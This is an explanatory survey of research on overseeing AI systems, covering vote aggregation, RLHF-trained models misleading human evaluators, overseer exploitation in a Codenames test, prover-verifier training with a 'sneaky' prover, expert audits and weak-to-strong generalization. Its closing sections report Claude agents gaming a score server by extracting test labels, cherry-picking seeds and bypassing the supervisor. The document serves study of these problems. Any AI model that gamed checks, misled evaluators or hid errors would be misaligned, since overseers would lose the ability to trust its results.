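### Combining several people's judgements

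When several people judge the same output, the simplest way to combine their verdicts is a majority vote. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, individual online workers without help were right 43.5% of the time, and a vote among three of them was right 49.9% of the time.

How much voting helps depends on whether evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose each evaluator is right 70% of the time on questions with two answers. In the first case, mistakes are independent and every question is equally hard. In the second, a fifth of the questions have a misleading feature, such as a faulty program that looks tidier than the correct one. Each evaluator is right only 10% of the time on these and 85% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%.

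| Number of voters | Independent mistakes | Some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out because only a few people make any particular one. But on the misleading questions, most people choose the same wrong answer. Adding voters makes that answer more certain to win, so accuracy cannot rise above 80% however many people vote. Keeping only the verdicts on which people strongly agree does not solve this, because about 90% of voters agree on the wrong verdicts.

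Shared mistakes may explain one result in Xu and colleagues' data. On one set of 60 questions about deception, individuals and the three-person vote both scored 73.3%. If the mistakes had been independent and the questions equally hard, the vote should have scored at least 82%. However, 60 questions are too few to rule out chance.

In a confidence-weighted vote between two options, someone who is right with probability p should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). One person who is 90% sure has a weight of 2.2, while two people who are each 60% sure have a combined weight of 0.8, so the first person outvotes the other two. This is the best rule if people's confidence matches their accuracy and their mistakes are independent. Independence is doubtful for Bowman and colleagues' participants, who had all questioned the same assistant.

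Developers can also choose better evaluators, usually by including some questions with known answers and keeping the people who do well on them. Someone must already be able to answer these questions, though, and skill on them may not carry over to harder ones. Keeping the people who agree most often with the majority doesn't require known answers, but in the example above it would count against anyone who saw through the misleading questions.

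Training can help too. Wu and colleagues gave their labellers extensive instructions. They often had a second labeller comment on the first one's work, and the first could reply. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also seem to have improved with practice. But if training teaches everyone the same mistaken rule, they will make the same mistakes instead of independent ones. In a sandwiching experiment, training based on experts' answers would also break the rule that experts stay out until the end.

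Combining judges who tend to make different mistakes is another way to reduce shared ones. In Xu and colleagues' tests, people were better at noticing signs of everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine computer operations. But people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, a gain too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. On the deception questions, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence didn't help identify which questions to leave to people.

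## How outputs come to satisfy evaluators without being right

Critics, debates and votes can make verdicts more accurate. But when a developer trains a model on those verdicts, the model's outputs change, and people who judged the old outputs well may misjudge the new ones.

Evaluators can approve a wrong answer because of its layout, its confident tone or evidence they don't have time to check, and training then makes similar answers more common. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone or know that the answer is wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the measure used to train it without doing what the measure is meant to capture.

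### How approval can rise without accuracy

Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and that an evaluator approves 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones (the false approval rate). The evaluator then approves 18 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. The approval rate is 42%, and 43% of the approved answers are correct.

Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, and the false approval rate rises to 60%. The evaluator now approves 18 correct answers and 48 wrong ones. Approval has gone up to 66%, but only 27% of the approved answers are correct, and the model is still right just 20% of the time. In general,

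approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f

where c is the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the evaluator approves, and f the false approval rate. Approval would also have reached 66% if the false approval rate had stayed at 30% and accuracy had risen to 60%. A developer who records only approval cannot tell these two cases apart.

The formula also shows that the incentive to produce convincing errors is greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong. At the start of the example, raising accuracy by one point adds t − f, or 0.6 points of approval, while raising the false approval rate by one point adds 1 − c, or 0.8 points. Once the false approval rate reaches 60%, another point of accuracy adds only 0.3 points. For a model that is already right 90% of the time, another point of false approval adds only 0.1. The result of training also depends on which change is easier to make, and making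 a wrong answer sound better may be much easier than finding the right one.

### Testing the effect on people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this pattern in two small models. One answered questions about long stories from QuALITY, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version of it with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

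The other model wrote Python programs for APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with about 34 tests each. In a pilot, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Correct verdicts earned more money. Accuracy barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose:

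| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from the model failing on different questions. The evaluators were not getting careless either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests.

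Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were more consistent, and people found their invented evidence more convincing. The model's programs also became harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

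Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance in this study. This fits the idea that a model can mislead people without deliberate deception, though the detector may have failed for other reasons. When the team rewarded correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved and the false approval rate rose much less.

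### The dispute over the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the story experiments. The software cut each story to roughly a tenth of its usual length, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

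They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason in writing before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text, and that popular training software often shortens inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper did not mention these choices and presented the training as standard practice.

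The programming result is harder to dismiss. The software cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

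The formula for approval helps explain why the missing text mattered so much. A model that cannot find the right answer can win more approval only by making wrong answers more convincing. Once the answers were in the text, training improved accuracy instead. The story experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training goes wrong, and are more relevant to tasks too hard for both the model and its evaluators.

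These models are also very small by current standards. Developers now rely heavily on automatic checks as well as human approval, and models exploit those checks too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a commentary that its author calls speculative, argues that reward hacking has become worse and more sophisticated as developers have scaled up training with automatic checks. It gives the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example.

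### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

A supervision method may pass an experiment only because the model never found the overseer's weaknesses. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which the model earns extra reward when a flawed overseer scores its work higher than a flawless one would.

The test uses a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A program, the guesser, then guesses the words in order of similarity to the clue, stopping at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses. Another program, the overseer, estimates this score, and its estimate is used as the reward. Suppose "apple" and "pear" are good words and "juice" is a bad one. The guesser may pick "juice" first when given the clue "fruit", but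 an overseer that never checks "juice" will still rate the clue highly.

One overseer ignored two of the four bad words. Even when the model got no extra reward for exploiting this flaw, its clues ended up with an average true score of 2.78, while the overseer's estimate averaged 4.22. With the extra reward, the true score fell to 1.73 but the estimate fell only to 4.00.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In the first, the model listed the good words that its clue was meant to bring up, so the overseer did not have to look for them. In the second, a critic also named bad words that it claimed the program would guess before one of those targets. These were the true scores:

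| Help for the overseer | Overseer's flaw | Ordinary training | Extra reward for exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| None | Ignores two bad words | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| None | Underrates two bad words | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| List of targets | Ignores two bad words | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| List of targets | Underrates two bad words | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| List and critiques | Ignores two bad words | 2.95 | 2.87 |
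| List and critiques | Underrates two bad words | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Both kinds of help made the overseer harder to exploit. The critic almost fully protected the overseer that ignored bad words, because it found those words for the overseer. With critiques, that overseer gave the right verdict on 91% of clues. The critic could not correct an overseer that looked at a bad word and misjudged it. Even with critiques, that overseer was right on 72% of clues, or 65% when the model had the extra reward.

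The researchers compare this to judging a draft law. An AI could read the whole draft and predict its effects, but a person would still have to decide whether those effects meet the law's goals. If people decide this badly, better reading and prediction will not help. The researchers therefore argue that anyone who expects an oversight method to work on new tasks should explain which weakness it makes up for.

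No people took part, and the researchers designed each flaw themselves. The game also favours critics. A commenter on the study pointed out that the best possible critique always names the bad word that decides the score, so a critic gains nothing by raising a convincing but false objection. In Kenton and colleagues' work on mathematics, by contrast, the opponent won votes from a weak judge by inventing quotations.

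### How much persuasion experiments tell us

Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing as a side effect of training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive leading models are when asked to persuade. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

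The AI moved people by about 13 points compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Two more coaching sessions, in which the debaters could practise against the AI, did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

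The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier work that also found that the amount of factual content in a reply is a main cause of persuasion. Findings differ on how much tailoring a message to the individual helps.

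These results do not measure how often evaluators accept wrong answers. Policy questions have no answer key, so someone who changes their mind has not necessarily made a mistake. The participants were giving opinions, not checking claims, and earned nothing for being right. Persuasion can also help an evaluator when the persuasive model is right. Judges in Khan and colleagues' study became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

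The finding about length is the most relevant to evaluation. Someone with three minutes to check an answer can't verify 294 words of factual claims as well as 54. A length limit is easy to impose, but it would remove only part of the effect, since the length-limited AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Wentworth's objection to sandwiching

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, commenting on Cotra's original proposal, thought its most likely failure was producing a model whose work looked good to its human supervisors without being good. He gave the example of someone who wants a design for a fusion power generator but understands the subject too little to ask the right questions, let alone judge the design. Researchers who measured success only by human feedback would select for work that looks good, and then count that work as a success.

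Wentworth wanted experts, and any data they had produced, kept out of training completely. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised this more. Clinicians can then score the result to find out whether a method has only taught the model to impress people who know little about medicine. Cotra also agreed that work which looks good without being good is a major problem. But she doubted that simple human feedback would produce the most impressive results, because a method that really closed the gap would look much better.

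Her reply depends on how accurately the experts score. The clinicians in Recchia and colleagues' study accepted about 56% of wrong answers, so a model could impress both non-experts and experts and still be wrong. If researchers revise a method after each expert review and keep the version that scores best, they also start to select for work that looks good to experts. Using new experts and new tasks for the final test would reduce this risk. Wentworth's objection still applies in full to tasks that are beyond every expert.

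### Training for answers that a weaker checker can verify

Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to mislead, but it can produce work that people cannot check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

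The researchers wanted solutions that were legible, meaning clear enough for someone to check. They defined this using a solver, called the prover, and a checker, called the verifier. Ideally, the helpful prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts, which is completeness. The verifier also rejects every wrong solution, even from an equally capable prover that is trying to fool it, which is soundness. Training aims to get closer to both in repeated rounds:

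1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using known answers. The solutions come from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. They give the prover one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
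3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again, so that the next verifier learns from the latest attempts to fool it.

The verifier was a much smaller model than the prover, and the first stage of its training used about a thousandth as much computing power. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Human checkers also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used no human judgements. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those the prover wrote at the start, and more of them were correct.

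When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that were easy to check, fewer of its solutions were correct than when they rewarded correctness alone. They call this loss the legibility tax. A developer might avoid it by letting the model reason in any form and then having it write a separate solution for people to check.

The method also needs a verifier of the right size. When the verifier was ten times smaller, training became unstable. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers also trained separate provers just to convince the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. These provers' accuracy fell below 20% against verifiers of the usual size from the early rounds, an extreme case of the process in the approval example.

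The greater difficulty is that both players learn from known answers, which developers lack for the tasks that most need oversight. A model could learn to write clearly on problems with known answers and carry the habit to other work, but Kirchner and colleagues tested only grade-school mathematics. The method also gives a model practice at hiding mistakes. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot over the rounds, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

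### Checking the evaluators with expert audits

A developer can detect a rising false approval rate by having experts re-examine a random sample of outputs. The sample has to include outputs that the evaluator rejected, because the false approval rate depends partly on how many wrong outputs were rejected. Experts who see only approved outputs can estimate what share of those is correct, which is 43% or 27% in the earlier example, but not the false approval rate.

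Suppose experts examine 200 random outputs from the model that is right 20% of the time. About 160 will be wrong, which is enough to measure a false approval rate of 30% to within about 7 points either way, and to detect a jump to 60% easily. If the model were right 95% of the time, 200 outputs would include only about ten errors, and the experts would need to examine about 3,200 to find 160. At 29 minutes each, the median time that Recchia and colleagues' clinicians reported, the first audit would take about 97 hours and the second about 1,550. Audits therefore take more expert time as the model improves, unless the developer can tell in advance where the errors are likely to be.

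Wen and colleagues also describe verdicts from experts working without a time limit as too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. They warn that a developer who reads a few examples may be fooled in the same way as the evaluators. A useful audit gives experts enough time and hides the earlier verdict from them, since knowing it can bias their search for evidence.

Planting known errors among the outputs, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did with bugs, is cheaper. But a fixed set of planted errors could miss the effect that Wen and colleagues reported. Their evaluators accepted more wrong answers because the trained model wrote more convincing ones, and the same evaluators might have caught old errors as often as before. The wrong answers in such a test therefore need to come from the current model.

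When a program can determine the right answer, developers can record separately whether each output was approved and whether it was correct. In *Countdown-Code*, a test environment for reward hacking, a model can either solve a mathematics problem or tamper with the test that checks its solution. The software records both whether the solution passed the test and whether it was correct.

Extra tests do not always expose cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models programming tasks on which they could cheat, for instance by writing the expected test answers into the program. Additional tests that the models had not seen did very little to improve detection. A language model that judged the work was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, but ambiguous cases remain unresolved.

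A developer could also use these checks in training, by penalising the model whenever one detects cheating, but *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that this could teach the model to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating. The same could happen with expert audits, because training on the auditors' verdicts rewards the model for satisfying the auditors. Keeping some audits out of training preserves an independent measure of false approval, but the developer then cannot use those verdicts, the most reliable available, to improve the model.

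## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Some wrong verdicts will end up in the training data however carefully a developer checks the evaluators. How much harm they do depends on what a capable model learns from labels that are only partly right. Testing this with people is slow and expensive, and on a task beyond every expert nobody could measure the result. To avoid these problems, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used only models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small language model, the weak supervisor, stood in for the human evaluator, and a much larger one, the strong student, stood in for the model that people can no longer supervise. The supervisor labels examples as well as it can, and the student trains on those labels. People can do these tasks, so the researchers know the right answers and can check how well the student does.

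Each experiment takes three training runs:

1. The researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels for half of the data. It then labels the other half, mistakes included.
2. They fine-tune the large model on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, stands for the best the large model can do on the task.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

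PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. The student has recovered 60% of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. The formula has the same form as the share of the expert gap closed, with the supervisor in place of the unassisted non-expert and the ceiling in place of the expert.

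PGR becomes unreliable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 80% by about 1.3 points. An error of that size in the student's score changes PGR by about 0.06 when the gap is 20 points, but by about 0.6 when the gap is 2 points, which is enough to make a useless method look good.

Published results show some of this sensitivity. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the same kind of student with two different supervisors on SciQ, a set of science questions. One supervisor was 28.7 points below the ceiling, so each extra point of student accuracy added 0.035 to PGR. The other was 9.6 points below, so each point added 0.104. A large difference in PGR between two methods may therefore come from a handful of test questions.

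### What plain training recovered

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had been trained only to predict text, with computing power that varied by a factor of about ten million. They first trained the stronger models simply to reproduce the weaker models' labels on three kinds of task.

The first task used 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. The researchers turned every item into a yes-or-no question, with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing would score 50%. The second task was chess puzzles, in which the model read the moves so far and had to write the best next move. In the third, the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred, which is what the reward model does in RLHF.

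| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain training | Effect of using a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Share rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Share falls |
| Predicting preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

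In nearly every case the student did better than its supervisor, even though plain training doesn't reward it for doing so. The next section discusses why. The result was weakest on the task closest to current practice, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on models far more capable than people unless researchers improved it. The "correct" labels for that task are themselves people's preferences, so even the ceiling model has only learned what people like.

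PGR can also make a method look better than it is, because it compares the student with the supervisor and not with the large model before it was trained on weak labels. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the large model 45% before fine-tuning, the trained student 40% and the ceiling model 60%. PGR is 0.5, even though training on the weak labels made the model worse. As in sandwiching, a fair test also needs to compare the student with the stronger model alone.

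### Smaller steps

In chess, plain training worked better when the two models were close in size, which suggested replacing one big step with several small ones. In this approach, called bootstrapping, the smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

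Training through intermediate models can recover more of the gap between the supervisor and the largest model. Suppose the supervisor scores 40% and the largest model could reach 80%. If training the largest model directly on the supervisor's labels recovers a tenth of the gap, it scores 44%. Now suppose there are two models in between, with ceilings of 50% and 65%, each model learns from the one before it, and each step recovers half of its gap. The scores rise from 40% to 45%, then 55%, then 67.5%, which recovers more than two-thirds of the original gap.

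In the real experiments, bootstrapping clearly improved the chess results, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy otherwise stopped rising as the gap widened. In preliminary tests, it produced only small gains on the language datasets and none in predicting preferences. This fits the table above, where small gaps had no advantage on those tasks.

AI safety researchers have long hoped to supervise very capable models by having humans train a model slightly better than themselves, which then trains the next. The chess result gives this idea some support. But the researchers in the chess experiment could check every intermediate model against the right answers, which they couldn't do with models that had passed human ability.

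### Letting the student disagree

A student that learns only to reproduce its supervisor's labels earns nothing for being right when the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, so that the student also gets credit for sticking to its own view:

(1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own hardened prediction)

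CE stands for cross-entropy, which grows as the student's probabilities move further from the target. Hardening a prediction means converting a probability to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The weight α sets how much the student's own predictions count.

The two terms together have the same effect as training on a single blended target. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that an answer is correct, while the student thinks 90%. The student's hardened prediction is 1. With α at 0.75, the target is

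0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825

so training now pushes the student towards "correct", against the supervisor's label. With α at 0, the target would be 0.3 and the student would learn to say "incorrect".

The team started every run with α at 0 and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns first from the supervisor what the task is, and only later gets to overrule it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. (The paper is not consistent about the starting point. Its introduction puts plain training of GPT-4 by a GPT-2-level supervisor at about half of the gap, which would make the improvement smaller.)

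Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it, plausibly because a student only slightly better than its supervisor is less likely to be right when the two disagree. The formula also doesn't distinguish justified disagreements from mistaken ones, so it makes a confidently wrong student even more confident.

The loss also relied on knowing the proportion of yes answers in the data. If the student counted everything above 50% as a yes, it could drift towards answering yes to nearly everything and then reinforce that bias. Burns and colleagues prevented this by setting the cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes, which matched the balance they had built into the datasets. This made little difference for most tasks and pairs of models, but it helped a lot in a few. Setting the cut-off this way is practical only when there are few possible answers,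 so the method does not carry over directly to writing an essay or a program.

For predicting preferences, the team trained the student further on the text of the conversations and replies before showing it any weak labels. This text didn't indicate which replies people had preferred. The extra training raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received it too. It may have made the relevant knowledge easier to bring out with weak labels. But some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could also have learned something about good answers from the text itself.

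### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

The confidence loss gives the student's own answer the same weight on every question. Lang and colleagues varied that weight from question to question. They first trained their student, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B, to estimate the probability that it knew the answer to a question, written P(IK) for "I know". To do this, they had it answer science questions from a separate dataset called ARC, marked its answers against the correct ones, and trained it to predict which it would get right.

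Then they applied this to the questions they wanted to train on:

1. If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the label, and the weak label is not used.
2. If P(IK) is lower, the weak label stays but moves a little towards the labels of similar questions. It keeps 90% of its value, and the remaining 10% comes from an average over the other questions in the batch, with the most similar ones counting most.
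3. The student trains on the resulting mixture.

For example, if the weak label gives an answer a 40% chance of being right and the average for similar questions is 80%, the new label is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80%, or 44%. The average includes the student's own labels, so questions it can answer help correct the labels of questions it cannot.

The researchers compared the method with plain training and the confidence loss on SciQ and two other datasets. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA has questions about everyday situations that need some reading between the lines. The figures are PGR:

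| Supervisor | Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Plain training | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | Selective labels | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Plain training | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Selective labels | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Selective labels did better every time. The confidence loss never came near the 80% that Burns and colleagues reported, and in one case the student did worse than its supervisor. The models here are smaller and there are only three datasets, but the comparison suggests that the original result depends a good deal on the models and tasks.

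The selective method had an advantage over the others because it used correct labels for the ARC questions. Lang and colleagues tested how much those labels helped by training a student to estimate P(IK) while still using the weak label for every question. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this student reached 0.64 on SciQ, 0.33 on BoolQ and 0.30 on CosmosQA. The extra training therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the selective method's improvement over plain training on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Choosing between labels added the rest, which was 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 points of accuracy respectively.

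The method's usefulness on new kinds of work depends on whether a student that has learned to recognise what it knows about one subject can do so in another. Lang and colleagues measured how often P(IK) was higher for a question the model could answer than for one it could not. After training on ARC alone, this was 89% for SciQ and about 80% for CosmosQA, but only 48% for GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Chance would give 50%, so on a task like GSM8K the student would be choosing whose label to trust more or less at random. The paper nevertheless lists mathematics among the subjects to which P(IK) carries over. Training on GSM8K itself raised the figure only to 69%.

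### How a small model differs from a person

All these experiments assume that a small model's mistakes can substitute for a person's. Burns and colleagues identified two ways this comparison is likely to be too optimistic.

A future model might copy its human supervisor's errors much more easily than GPT-4 could copy a smaller model's. It will have been trained on vast amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including a person's mistaken verdict. GPT-4 had no such practice at predicting a smaller model's mistakes. To test an extreme case, the researchers added a sentence to each question that revealed the supervisor's answer, so that the student could easily copy it. Average PGR on the language datasets fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

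The other difference is that the strong models had already seen people do the tasks well. Their training text surely contained science questions like those in SciQ, with answers. No such text exists for abilities that no person has. With only five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models in the study also did about as well on many of the language tasks as they did after full fine-tuning on correct labels. Weak labels should more easily bring out knowledge that a model needs so few examples to use.

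The team also tested a task without this advantage, classifying photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student, built on a model called DINO that was trained on images without labels, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. So a student can surpass its supervisor even when its pretraining data contains no examples of people doing the task, though one experiment with photographs is weak evidence about tasks such as finding security flaws in code.

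The experiments also differ from real supervision in other ways. The supervisor was trained on correct labels, while people who face a new kind of problem may have none. It also labelled a fixed set of examples, whereas in RLHF the model being trained writes the outputs and can learn to exploit its evaluators. A student that recovers most of the gap in predicting preferences could still be exploited by another model when used as its reward model. Burns and colleagues left testing this for later work, along with checking the comparison against human supervision, for instance by having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest models.

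They also assumed that the strong model has no aims of its own before this training starts. A model with its own aims might answer badly on purpose, which would be a version of the hidden disloyalty in the objection to Cotra's proposal.

### Handing the search to Claude

Since experiments of this kind need no people and produce a single number, AI agents can run them too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could write code, train models and decide for itself what to try next.

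The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters) and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion). Both are tiny by current standards, but a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. Half of the final test came from the same collections as the training data and half from others, to catch methods that had only learned the quirks of one collection. Two more tasks, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking computer programs, tested whether the methods worked beyond comparing chatbot replies.

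The agents never received the correct labels. They sent their students' predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. They shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the student's internal workings or changing the weight given to different examples. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and made less progress.

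Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days and about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison is less even than it looks, because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and began with the researchers' code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also allowed a wider range of methods than Burns and colleagues had, including some that hardly depend on what the student learns from weak labels. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, relied heavily on the student's own consistency. If a student thinks reply A has a 70% chance of being better than reply B, it should still give B a 30% chance when the two appear in the opposite order. After briefly training the student on selected weak labels, the method made small random changes to it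 and, without using any labels, moved it in the directions that made its answers more confident and more consistent. The figure of 0.97 is therefore best read as a measure of how much ability one can draw out of a model by any method that doesn't use correct labels.

One of the agents' simpler ideas was to train the student first on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, and then on all of them with smaller adjustments. This reached 0.68.

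### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the agents looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues predicted none of these:

- A training run depends partly on chance, through the random seed, a number that fixes things like the order of the examples. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many seeds, kept the one that scored best on the test, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.
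- Agents worked out correct test labels from the server's replies. They changed a single prediction, sent everything in again, and looked at whether PGR rose or fell. They did this for the five test questions about which they were least certain.
- On the programming task, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student's own knowledge. They also sorted programs by which language model had probably written them, since some models were right more often.
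- On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually the correct one, and ignored the supervisor.

Running a program to check it counts as cheating here because the experiment is meant to represent tasks for which nobody has such a check. Outside the experiment, a developer who can check a program by running it should do so.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. Disqualifying them does not solve the larger problem that the agents could submit as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The winning method's score on such data is likely to be too high, even if nobody cheats.

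If an agent submits 100 equally good students, each with a true PGR of 0.80, and chance moves each score by about 0.05 either way, the best of the 100 will score about 0.93 on average. Extracting labels could matter much less than this selection effect. On a test of 1,000 questions with a gap of 20 points, five labels could raise PGR by at most 0.025. Nobody has measured how much of the 0.97 comes from selection. The team found that limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their attempts and found the same tricks.

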